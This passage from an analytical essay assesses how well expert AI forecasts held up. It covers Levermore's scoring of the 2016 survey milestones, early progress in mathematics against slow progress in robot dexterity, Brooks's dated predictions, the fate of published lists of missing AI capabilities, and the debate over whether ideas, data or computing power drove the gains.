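Levermore (2023), writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, scored the first wording in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. Because a lab could take up to a year to implement a feasible task, he used the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey and gave labs one more year to show a result publicly. He estimated that the researchers had expected AI to meet about nine milestones by then, and judged that it had met ten. His 90% interval for the number met was seven to 15.

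The table gives 13 of the 32, with the forecasts from both wordings and Levermore's verdicts.

| Milestone | Years until an even chance | Chance within ten years | Met by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | 70% | Yes |
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 4 | 90% | No |
| Answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert | 5 | 50% | Yes |
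| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee | 5.5 | 55% | No |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 7 | 25% | No |
| Write readable Python code for simple algorithms | 10 | 50% | Yes |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy room | 10 | 65% | Yes |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 10 | 50% | No |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 10 | 57.5% | No |
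| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 10 | 30% | No |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 30 | 1% | No |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 35 | 5% | No |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 50 | 5% | No |

Levermore calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the researchers' forecasts. This is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, so 0 is perfect and always saying 50% gives 0.25. He rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability the researchers had been asked about, and raised anything below 10% to 10%. That puts 24 milestones at 10%, seven at 50% and one, poker, at 90%. Six of the 24 came true and add 0.81 each to the sum of squared differences, while the other 18 add 0.01 each. The seven at 50% add 0.25 each whether or not they came true, and poker adds 0.01. The total is 6.80, which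 divided by the 32 milestones gives 0.21.

Levermore points out that the rounding makes the researchers' forecasts look less accurate. They gave AI a 50% chance of writing the school essay within seven years, so their chance for 5.5 years was probably not far below 50%, but the calculation treats it as 10%.

Levermore rescored the forecasts with every date shifted to see whether the researchers had been too hopeful or too cautious overall. Dates 1.5 times later gave 0.27 (0.26 in his summary), and dates 1.5 times sooner gave 0.29. Shifts by a factor of 1.2 gave 0.25 and 0.24. He concluded that the researchers had been fairly accurate about the general pace. That conclusion holds, but by a smaller margin than he reported, because applying the same rounding rule to the shifted dates gives only 0.24 and 0.25 for the larger shifts.

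To check whether the researchers knew which milestones would come first, he also randomly reassigned the forecasts among the milestones, and the score worsened to 0.31. But that was a single shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles of the rounded forecasts is about 0.27. The forecasts gave eight milestones at least a 50% chance, and four of those came true. Someone picking eight of the 32 at random would include at least four of the ten successes about 19% of the time. The researchers compare even less well with a forecaster who expected nine successes but had no idea which ones. That forecaster could have given every milestone a 28% chance and scored 0.22. The researchers' estimate of how many milestones AI would reach was good, but there is little evidence that they could tell which ones.

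The verdicts are open to dispute. Zhang and colleagues counted the Atari milestone as met because DeepMind's program Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark in March 2020, but Levermore did not. Either verdict is defensible, since the milestone covers all Atari games and the benchmark only a selection. Changing the verdict would raise the score from 0.21 to 0.24. Also counting the school essay as met, three months after ChatGPT appeared, would raise it to 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to everything. The result is therefore weak support for any claim about expertise, because changing two arguable verdicts would overturn it.

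Zhang and colleagues had earlier counted the milestones met by 1 January 2022. By their method, the 2016 forecasts implied an expected 3.92 by then, with a 95% interval from one to seven. They counted two, Atari and poker, which was below expectation but within the interval. Their numbers are lower than Levermore's partly because he counted later, after ChatGPT, and probably also because they used a stricter standard of public achievement.

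Levermore notes that he counted only public results, so a lab may have met milestones that he marked as unmet. Some of the game milestones may be unmet only because no strong lab tried them. The surveyed researchers gave Angry Birds a 90% chance within ten years, the highest of any milestone, but a win there would have brought a lab little attention after the victories at Go and poker.

### Mathematics arrived early

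In a note on the LessWrong version of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Levermore declined to rescore the milestones for GPT-4 but said he would probably update the article in a year. No later scoring of all 32 milestones seems to exist. Some of the forecasts can still be compared with evidence from 2026, and they look worst in mathematics.

The 2016 respondents gave AI an even chance of matching the best Putnam entrants within 35 years, by 2051. The Putnam is an annual contest for undergraduates in North America, with hard problems that have known solutions. The respondents gave AI an even chance of reaching the theorem milestone within 50 years, by 2066. That milestone requires a system to come up with theorems worthy of top journals and prove them, routinely and autonomously.

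*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes a test on research mathematics. In August 2026 a version of ChatGPT, 5.6 Sol Ultra, compiled 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that studies curved shapes with differential equations. It chose conjectures it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving, which ruled out the most famous problems. Over the next three weeks, copies of the model looked for proofs and counterexamples, searched the literature and ran calculations. A separate copy checked every claimed solution. The researchers then had all the proofs formalised in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

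The model had already solved two of the conjectures while compiling the list. Formal checking makes these results more credible than the model's unchecked claims would be, although a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original conjecture. Six other entries turned out to have published solutions that the model had missed, and a journal would not publish a proof of something already proved. The model also took its conjectures from existing mathematics, and proving a moderately well-known conjecture may not be enough for a top journal. The test therefore does not show that AI has fully met the milestone, but a forecast of 2066 now looks decades too late.

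The same evidence counts less directly against the forecast that AI would need until 2051 to win the Putnam, a student contest. Contestants work under a time limit and cannot look anything up, whereas the model had three weeks and the internet. But the respondents expected AI to reach the Putnam milestone 15 years before the theorem milestone, so a system that can settle open conjectures suggests that 2051 was too late.

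Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers again in late 2019 and repeated 18 of the milestones. The date by which respondents gave a milestone an even chance of being met moved 29.3 years earlier for the Putnam, 11.9 years earlier for theorems and 24.7 years earlier for a bestselling novel. For 13 of the 18, the date was earlier than in 2016, even though the new question asked when a lab would publicly achieve the task, which is a stricter test than feasibility. If three years of ordinary progress can move a forecast almost three decades earlier, the original date contained very little information.

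Researchers can be wrong about the near future too. The 2019 respondents gave an even chance of the Atari milestone by 2024, but DeepMind announced Agent57 five to six months after they answered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts a later experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) both underestimated progress on MATH, a test of competition-style problems. They had thought scores as high as the real ones very unlikely. By the second year the AI experts were doing better, but the superforecasters still guessed too low.

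A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* made a similar complaint about the next survey, in 2022. The reader said that experts still put several milestones about five years away, but ChatGPT reached them within months, and that AI had clearly met at least one other already. This is one reader's judgement, but if it is right, some experts also didn't know what AI could already do.

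### Robots arrived late

Levermore found that AI had advanced faster than the researchers expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics. All three physical milestones (laundry, LEGO and the 5 km race) were unmet in February 2023.

The laundry forecast has turned out poorly. Under the first wording, the researchers gave the milestone an even chance of being met by the end of 2021 and a 90% chance by mid-2026. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that progress on hands with fingers has been very slow and that learning methods have not sped it up. He says suction grippers have improved a great deal and now pick objects from jumbled piles much better than any articulated hand. In videos from makers of humanoid robots, he sees mostly a pinch grasp, at a speed too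 slow to be useful.

Brooks did not test a robot on laundry or LEGO, and he is hardly neutral, since he has built and sold robots of other designs for decades. But he cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from December 2025 in which executives of humanoid robot companies played down expectations of their own products, despite their commercial interest in raising them. A robot that folded clothes as quickly as a shop employee would be a striking exception to what Brooks and the executives describe, so the milestone was most likely still unmet at the start of 2026, four years after the date by which the survey gave it an even chance.

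LEGO is a milder case because the researchers gave it an even chance by 2026 and a 90% chance only by 2031. Assembling any set from its instructions requires the fine handling of small parts that Brooks finds missing, so this milestone was probably unmet too. But half of all even-chance forecasts should fail by their date, so we can infer little about the forecasters from one failure.

Brooks blames the training. He says companies teach robots mainly from what can be seen, while skilled handling depends on forces, weight and touch. If he is right, more of the same kind of video will not solve the problem. Slow and expensive practice, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders blamed for the delay in self-driving cars, may also be delaying robot hands.

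### Brooks's own dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He wanted people to be able to "hold me to whether I turn out to be right or wrong". Most of the predictions give the earliest year an event could happen, the latest year, or both.

In the prediction that deals most directly with a missing idea, Brooks said that a generally accepted "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody was already working on it and had published papers about it. He scores this as correct. Large language models became the big thing in 2023, and the paper that introduced their design, *Attention Is All You Need*, was published in June 2017. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) also reported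 the prediction as a success.

The prediction was only a limited success. Brooks did not know what the next big thing would be, and says he was lucky with the date. At the start of 2023 he still thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. He also writes that language models are built on deep learning networks, with many more layers. On a strict reading of "beyond deep learning", then, the prediction has not come true yet, but it has until 2027.

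Brooks estimated how fast a research idea becomes a widely accepted technology. He explains that he drew on 42 years of watching the field to predict the speeds of research, hype and deployment. Predicting those speeds takes a different skill from identifying the missing idea. His record suggests that a forecaster can get a date roughly right even with a wrong idea, or no idea, of how the gap will close.

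He did less well on a more specific entry, a conversational agent that keeps long-term context and avoids recognisable patterns. He expected a laboratory version no earlier than 2023 and deployed systems in 2025. In his scorecard for 2024, he judged that ChatGPT avoided recognisable patterns but had no lasting memory beyond the text it was given. Two years later, he called his original date too optimistic.

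In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (mid-2026), Brooks settled seven more predictions ahead of their dates, which left 19 open. In two of the seven, he had predicted that robots able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, and robots able to carry a parcel from a van into a house, would not be in use before 2028. He saw no solid demonstration of either, so he counted both predictions as correct.

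Many of Brooks's correct predictions say only that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is wrong only if the event comes before 2028, so it is correct even if the event never happens. Brooks acknowledges this problem in his space predictions, two of which he expects to mark "not wrong" although he now thinks they were wildly optimistic. He also scores himself, and sometimes has to decide whether a service that relies on hidden human help counts as the thing he predicted. Still, his caution about robots has held up much better than the survey's forecast of an even chance of laundry folding within 5.5 years.

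### From narrow milestones to human-level AI

Grace and colleagues hoped that the short-range milestones would show how reliable individual experts are. There was reason for optimism about the forecasts, since averaging many people's forecasts usually beats picking one person at random, and long-term progress in fields such as computer hardware has been fairly regular even when single breakthroughs were not. Levermore treats his result as slight support for the researchers' dates for milestones that are still unresolved. He is more cautious about their dates for human-level AI, because he found no evidence either way about whether people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over decades.

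The 2019 data provide some evidence that researchers forecast the milestones and human-level AI separately. Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between respondents' milestone forecasts and their dates for human-level AI, though they could have missed a weak one because each respondent dated only three milestones. But if researchers had based their dates on lists of missing abilities, those who expected the abilities sooner should also have expected human-level AI sooner.

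The 2016 medians are also inconsistent with each other. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Proving theorems is one of those tasks, so it cannot come later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet under the first wording, the median was 50 years for proving theorems and 40 for high-level machine intelligence. Different people answered the two questions, so individuals may not have contradicted themselves, but as a group they did not date high-level machine intelligence by its slowest task.

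A fair average score is less useful than it seems to a forecaster who does follow that rule, because a Brier score gives all 32 milestones equal weight, while the date for the whole list may depend on one of them. If half the items on a list arrive five years earlier than forecast and the other half five years later, the average error is zero. But if the item with the latest forecast date is among the late ones, human-level AI still comes five years late. The survey's errors are mixed in this way, with mathematics early and laundry late.

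Which misses matter for forecasting human-level AI depends on how the term is defined. The survey's definition includes physical work, so slow progress on robot hands delays human-level AI under that definition, however well machines do mathematics. If the definition covers only cognitive tasks, folding laundry and assembling LEGO no longer count. The clearest large misses that remain are in mathematics, where the researchers surveyed expected progress decades later than it came.

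## Which listed gaps closed, and what closed them

The lists by Russell, Lake and colleagues, and Marcus are undated, but we can still check whether AI has gained the listed capabilities, and how. For gap enumeration, how they were gained matters more, because it shows whether each one needed its own targeted insight, meaning a new idea found by research aimed at that one gap, or whether a few developments closed many gaps together.

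### The three lists in 2026

The table gives a verdict on every entry. "Closed" means AI systems now do what the author said they could not, on the kind of task the author used as an example. "Partly closed" means they do it in some settings, usually text and software, but not others. "Disputed" means systems do well on many tests of the ability, but researchers disagree about whether the systems have it. The verdicts are judgements, and a stricter reader could downgrade several entries. Causality is on two lists but has one row.

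| Entry | List | Status in 2026 | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and common sense | Russell | Disputed | Scaling |
| Cumulative learning | Russell | Partly closed | Scaling |
| Planning over long time scales | Russell | Partly closed | Scaling and a targeted insight |
| Management of its own thinking | Russell | Partly closed | Targeted insight |
| Intuitive physics | Lake and colleagues | Partly closed | Scaling |
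| Intuitive psychology | Lake and colleagues | Disputed | Scaling |
| Compositionality | Lake and colleagues | Partly closed | General method, then scaling |
| Causality | Lake and colleagues, Marcus | Disputed | Scaling |
| Learning-to-learn | Lake and colleagues | Partly closed | Scaling |
| Fast inference | Lake and colleagues | Disputed | Scaling |
| Planning combined with habit | Lake and colleagues | Partly closed | Targeted insight |
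| Data | Marcus | Partly closed | Scaling |
| Transfer | Marcus | Partly closed | Scaling |
| Hierarchy | Marcus | Closed | General method, then scaling |
| Open-ended inference | Marcus | Closed | Scaling, then a targeted insight |
| Prior knowledge | Marcus | Closed | Scaling |
| Transparency | Marcus | Open | None yet |
| Stability | Marcus | Open | None yet |
| Trust | Marcus | Open | None yet |
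| Engineering | Marcus | Open | None yet |

The "general method" is the transformer, which its inventors designed mainly for translation. "Scaling" means scaling transformers that predict text, so even the rows that list only scaling depend on the transformer. The "targeted insight" in all four rows is training models to reason at length before they answer.

AI systems now have little trouble with Marcus's examples of hierarchy and open-ended inference. Marcus had argued that a system cannot work out who is leaving if it cannot represent the difference between "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary". The version of ChatGPT that settled open conjectures in August 2026 had to follow far more complicated statements and combine many of them in one proof. The gap in prior knowledge closed in a way he had not asked for. The training text contains Newton's laws many times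 over, and a user can add a fact by typing it in, but developers still can't write the laws directly into a network's connections.

The entry on data shows why so many of the verdicts are "partly". Marcus invented the word "schmister", meaning a sister over 10 and under 21, to show that people can use a new concept after hearing a single definition. A current language model can do the same if its input includes the definition. But developers first have to train it on tens of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), a figure the AI forecaster Tamay Besiroglu gave in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Models now need huge numbers of examples for one long training run rather than for each new task. The gaps in learning-to-learn and cumulative learning have also only partly closed, because a model can build on what it knows within a conversation but does not normally retain what it learned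 after the conversation ends.

Planning was weak as recently as early 2025. Ege Erdil, Besiroglu's co-founder at the automation start-up Mechanize, told Patel about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude played the game Pokémon Red. Claude got stuck for 48 hours in a cave called Mount Moon, though it could probably have told a human player how to get through. By August 2026, copies of ChatGPT had spent three weeks working on research problems. They made many separate attempts at separate conjectures, so this is weaker evidence that a model can follow a single plan for weeks. Intuitive physics has a similar split between knowledge and action. Models answer written questions about objects well, but Brooks found at the start of 2026 that robots still handled real objects slowly and clumsily.

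All four open entries are Marcus's, and three of them concern what people can know or guarantee about a system. Erdil (2025) notes in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that language models perform many tasks without anyone understanding their internal computations, which is Marcus's complaint about transparency. On engineering, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* acknowledges that it is hard to say in advance how much the newest training method will help on a given test. On trust, the researchers behind the 2026 conjecture test still had a computer check every proof. The fourth entry, stability, is open because the model's connections stay fixed after training while the world changes, although web search partly makes up for this.

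### How text prediction beat a test of common sense

Common sense is half of Russell's first entry, and researchers had a test for it. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 and published it in 2011. He published an expanded version with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in 2012. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), by Kocijan, Davis and colleagues including Morgenstern and Marcus, tells its history.

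The challenge takes its name from Terry Winograd, who gave this example in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences like these, which differ in a word or two that changes what the pronoun refers to. The program sees one sentence, picked at random from the pair, and chooses between two answers, so guessing scores 50% on average. So does a rule such as "pick the nearest noun", because it fails on one sentence of every pair. Levesque also ruled out pairs that simple word association could settle. He and his colleagues supposed that a program would then need to know what people know about subjects such as permits and violence.

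These are the main results on the standard set of 273 sentences, apart from the 2016 contest, which used 60 related pronoun problems:

| Year | System | Extra training on pronoun problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best of six contest entries | Not comparable | 58% |
| 2018 | Rule-based program that searches for relevant knowledge | No | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Language model of the older LSTM type | No | 63.7% |
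| 2019 | GPT-2, a transformer | No | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, a transformer | Yes | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, a transformer | Yes | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, a transformer | No | 88.3% |

In one study, people scored 92.1% on 143 of the sentences. In another, they scored 86.5% on the full set, a figure that Kocijan and colleagues call anomalously low.

Most early attempts tried to close the gap directly, with programs that turned a sentence into a logical form, fetched relevant facts from a database or a web search, and reasoned from them. One program solved 84.2% of a slightly larger set when people prepared the sentences and supplied the background facts by hand, but fewer than 50% with an automatic parser. The reasoning step therefore worked fairly well, and the difficulty was getting the right knowledge into the program.

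Language models get that knowledge as a by-product of learning to predict text. They give every sentence a probability, so a researcher can replace the pronoun with each candidate and choose the more probable version. Nobody has to write down that councils refuse permits when they fear trouble, because the training text contains enough sentences about councils, permits and trouble. As the models grew between 2018 and 2020, their scores without extra training rose from 63.7% to 88.3%. GPT-3 had much the same design as GPT-2 but over a hundred times as many parameters.

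RoBERTa passed 90% before GPT-3 appeared, after training on WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar problems written by paid online workers. WinoGrande was research aimed at the gap, but it contributed data more than a new idea about common sense. GPT-3 then came within two percentage points of that score without that training, so the extra examples brought the result forward by some months at most.

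Kocijan and colleagues deny that the scores show common sense. They cite Yanai Elazar and others, who attributed the apparent progress to lax scoring, clues left in the sentences and answers that had leaked into the training text. When Elazar's group changed the task to correct for such problems, the models did significantly worse. Another group had found that 37 of the 273 sentences can be solved from simple word patterns. That flaw alone explains little, since a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57%. The other objections are more serious, but Elazar's group studied models with extra training on the task, so its analysis doesn't cover systems like GPT-3.

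The evidence from 2022 reliably shows what mistake the designers made, because two of them describe it themselves, but it cannot settle whether AI has common sense in 2026. The designers had assumed that a machine must solve the problem the way people do. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would produce clever brute-force techniques and no understanding. That April, the researcher Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably crack it. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the BERT system that scored 72.5%. Hofstadter and Hovy both doubted that a program needed common sense to do well on the test, and they didn't have to know how anyone would beat it to doubt this.

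### Training models to manage their own thinking

Russell's fourth entry, managing a system's own thinking, closed differently. An ordinary language model does about the same amount of computation for each token of its answer, however hard the question is. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which Epoch AI describes as the first reasoning model. It writes out intermediate steps before it answers and can spend longer on harder problems.

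Developers start with a model trained to predict text, train it further on examples of worked reasoning, and then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. In the simplest version, the model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. If checking a result or starting again tends to lead to correct answers, the model learns to do it more often, so nobody has to specify which thoughts are useful.

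Epoch AI measured this gain by estimating how much more computing power the older method would have needed for the same result. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating training computing power to test scores for a family of OpenAI models, then found the amount at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score. The compute-equivalent gain is that amount divided by the amount used to train the non-reasoning model. For o1 over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, the gain was about ninefold on a test of PhD-level science questions. Estimates for Anthropic's Claude models ranged from one to 100 times, with a central value of about ten. The extra training probably used less than 20% of the original amount of computing power.

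Epoch AI calls these figures highly uncertain because it had few data points and had to guess which older model each reasoning model was built from. About half of Claude's gain came from longer thinking at the time of use, which made its output ten to 20 times as long, so part of the computing has moved from training to everyday running. Scores rose on nearly all the tests Epoch AI looked at, but about one in ten showed essentially no benefit. The improvement was largest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answer.

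Capability trends fit this account only loosely. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models' scores on its combined index rose by about eight points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI connects this with the rise of reasoning models, but the change came about five months before o1 appeared, so something else may have contributed. The areas where progress sped up are more informative than the date. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures sped up, and these were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth, a test that allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

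Reasoning training is the clearest targeted insight in the table, because researchers set out to make models better at multi-step problems and succeeded. But the methods they used were general. Reinforcement learning was decades old and had already produced the Atari and Go programs that Marcus and Russell discussed. It doesn't include a theory of how a mind should allocate its attention, which a reader of Russell's entry might have expected the breakthrough to be. Developers also scaled up reasoning training quickly, increasing the amount about tenfold within months, from o1 to its successor o3, according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*.

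It also helped with an entry that Lake and colleagues had listed separately, combining planning with habit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, is a single model that can answer directly or think at length first. This only partly meets either entry, because the user could limit how many tokens the model used for thinking, and a system in full control of its own thinking would set that limit itself.

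### Why reasoning looked easy afterwards

In his interview with Besiroglu and Erdil, Patel said that turning a text predictor into a usable chatbot had taken perhaps 1% more computing power, as had adding reasoning. He had expected reasoning to be complicated, but it turned out to be simple. He suggested that agency, the ability to pursue a goal over a long series of actions, might be just as simple.

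Besiroglu replied that reasoning looks easy only in hindsight. Somebody trying to build a reasoning model in 2015 would have had to train on tens of thousands of chips and solve new problems at every tenfold increase in scale. They would have needed tens of trillions of tokens to give the model knowledge that later training could draw on. They would also have had to make the model much faster, because reinforcement learning needs vast numbers of long attempts and users don't want a model that produces a couple of tokens a second. The last step was short because other people had spent years on the earlier ones. He expected agency to look fairly simple in hindsight too, after years of similar work.

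Patel answered that researchers in 2025, unlike those in 2015, could start from a model with broad knowledge and had several methods for building on it, so perhaps the big missing piece was already in place. Erdil pointed out that people could have said the same about AlphaZero, which had impressed many people by learning chess and Go from scratch. When researchers tried to apply its approach to mathematics, it did not work very well.

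Besiroglu's argument is a strong warning against measuring difficulty by the size of the last step. It also shows how a list of missing capabilities can mislead a forecaster. One entry such as "management of its own thinking" can cover half a dozen unlisted requirements, so a forecast based on a short list can be too optimistic. But most of the work he describes, on chips, text and faster models, also served every other ability, so developers only had to do it once. A forecaster who counts that work separately under each remaining entry will expect too long a wait.

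Erdil also thought that reasoning might have looked tractable in advance. Many of AI's milestones since 1950, including chess and Go, were forms of complex reasoning, so one could reasonably have expected progress on reasoning to come early. This argument is a better guide than the number of gaps on a list, because it helps predict which gaps will close first. But he made it after the fact, and people had long drawn the opposite lesson from chess, that skill in a closed game is little evidence of an ability to think in general.

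### Whether ideas or computing power did the work

Some people conclude that the gaps closed without new ideas. The best-known argument for expecting this is computer scientist Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods that could use more computing power eventually beat methods that researchers had built around human knowledge of the subject. The Winograd case and few-shot learning follow the same pattern. *Language Models Are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, showed that the model could often do a new task from a few examples in its input, without further training. Smaller models had done this poorly or not at all, and the developers had added no new mechanism for it. A limited form of learning-to-learn, one of Lake and colleagues' seven ingredients, appeared as models got larger.

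Sutton didn't claim that ideas are unnecessary, however. He named search and learning as the methods that benefit from more computing power, and people had to invent those methods. The transformer, training on human feedback and reasoning training also count against the strict claim. In training on human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training then favours the kind they prefer. Developers used this method to turn text predictors into assistants that follow instructions.

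Several studies have tried to estimate how much progress came from better algorithms and how much from better hardware. An older point of comparison is a 2013 study by Katja Grace, lead author of the 2016 survey paper, which covered chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), she found that algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as hardware. She considered this figure optimistic, because people notice and measure the problems on which progress is fast.

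In the study usually taken as the starting point for language models, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that better methods reduced the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Computing power itself grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period. By these figures, methods account for nearly two fifths of the progress on a logarithmic scale. But this kind of estimate counts as "algorithmic" any progress that growth in computing power doesn't explain, and it doesn't show whether that progress came from two ideas or 200. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain these results in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

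Gundlach and colleagues looked for the ideas by experiment. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing power the model needed to predict text equally well. Most replacements increased the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the step from the older LSTM network to the transformer, made a difference of a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate results. Adding published estimates for innovations they had not tested still left the total below 100, far short of 22,000.

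They found the explanation by training both kinds of network at several sizes. Let L be a model's prediction error above the minimum that any model could reach, and C the computing power used in training. For the LSTM, L = a × C^(−p), and for the transformer, L = b × C^(−q). The transformer's error falls faster, so q is larger than p. To match an LSTM trained with C, a transformer needs (b/a)^(1/q) × C^(p/q). Its advantage is therefore

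C ÷ [(b/a)^(1/q) × C^(p/q)] = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q),

which grows with C because p/q is less than one. In the experiments the advantage rose from 7.9 to 29 as the target became more demanding. Extended to the budgets of 2023, it reaches 352.

The benefit of one other change also grew with scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more text, but it recommended too little text. A DeepMind team corrected the rule in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction contributed a factor of 3.7, and that all the innovations whose benefit is the same at every scale contributed a combined factor of 2.6. Multiplied by the transformer's factor, these give a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of that total and the corrected rule for 16%.

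This makes it partly meaningless to ask whether ideas or computing power produced the progress. The transformer's gain was a factor of eight in a small experiment and several hundred in a large training run. Most of that gain depended on the extra computing power, which would itself have achieved far less without the transformer. The steady improvement that earlier studies measured also need not reflect a steady supply of ideas, since two ideas and a computing budget that grew about fourfold a year would produce much the same curve. This weakens forecasts like the Median Group's, which assume that insights arrive at a constant pace.

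These numbers are much less certain than the pattern. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the results extrapolate several orders of magnitude beyond anything the researchers trained. Better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap, since few people have tried to scale that design. The total is also smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5.

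*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a different reading of the same result. Researchers may have found ideas that work best at large scale because their employers were scaling. Had budgets stayed flat, they might have looked for ideas that help small models, and perhaps found them. If so, the history shows which methods people look for when computing power is growing fast, not that progress in methods must always wait for more of it.

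Better training text is a third candidate, besides conceptual breakthroughs and more computing power. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which Patel published on the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, combined model designs from successive years between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from those years, trained each combination from scratch, and tested the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The early collection held only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while the late one used an automatic filter trained to pick the text that improves a model most.

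This comparison starts from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the change that contributes most to Gundlach and colleagues' total. The models were also small, and according to the write-up, careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which can learn from mediocre text as well. The write-up adds that much work on model design was meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down, not to improve efficiency, and that a small experiment can't show the value of that work. Within these limits, the result suggests that once the transformer existed, much of the further improvement in text prediction came from work on data.

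All these studies cover only the first stage of training, so they miss human feedback and reasoning. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that such changes are important but "not really quantifiable" as efficiency. Epoch AI tried to quantify one anyway, estimating a factor of ten for reasoning, and a footnote to that estimate shows the difficulty. When a gain is very large, the equivalent amount of ordinary training may be impossible because there isn't enough text in the world. In that case, scaling the older method could not have produced the same gain in practice, however much money a company had.

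Estimates of the overall speed of algorithmic progress could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so they can't establish the exact share due to ideas. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* follows the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute and arrives at the figure in its title. The error bars of the estimates that Epoch AI collected run from 1.1 to 300 times a year.

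### Few ideas, and not the ones on the lists

Most of the progress on the closed and partly closed gaps came from about five developments: the transformer, the training of large models on very large amounts of text, a better balance between model size and data, human feedback, and reasoning training. Some of these were new ideas, but only a few were needed. Training on large amounts of text was an old technique at a new scale, and the better balance between model size and data came from correcting a measurement. Sixteen of the 20 rows in the table show at least some progress, so each development helped with several entries. This is the common cause from the four-gap example, or something close to it, and a forecaster who added up separate waits for the 16 entries would have expected far too long a delay.

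The ideas that closed the gaps were also more general than the entries on the lists. No one found a theory of intuitive psychology or a module for causal reasoning. Marcus doubted that learning to predict the next frame of a film would be enough. Strictly speaking, he was right, since four of his ten limits are still open and developers did add other techniques. But next-word prediction, a similar method, did much more to close the other six than he expected. Lake and colleagues were closer to right, since they at least thought that using more data and computing power was worth exploring.

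This record isn't evidence that the remaining gaps will close in the same way. The gaps that general methods can close are closed first, so those that remain are increasingly ones that general methods don't close. The larger models and better data that closed other gaps have not closed the ones in transparency, trust and engineering guarantees.

The most important idea for closing the gaps on two of the lists, the transformer, was published in June 2017, before Marcus's ten limits and more than two years before Russell's book. The paper presented a better way to translate, and its results did not show that the same design would one day write programs or prove theorems. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such an innovation can look modest in small experiments, so researchers may fail to recognise it until somebody pays for a large one. A forecaster in 2019 could therefore have listed every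 missing ability correctly without being able to tell that the idea behind most of the coming progress had already been published.

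## Obstacles that no list contained

A list of missing abilities can also be too short. Lake and colleagues said theirs was incomplete, so a careful reader could have allowed for some unlisted gaps, meaning obstacles that mattered but were on no list at the time. Psychologists have found that people allow far too little for missing items, even when they know a list is incomplete.

### The car that would not start

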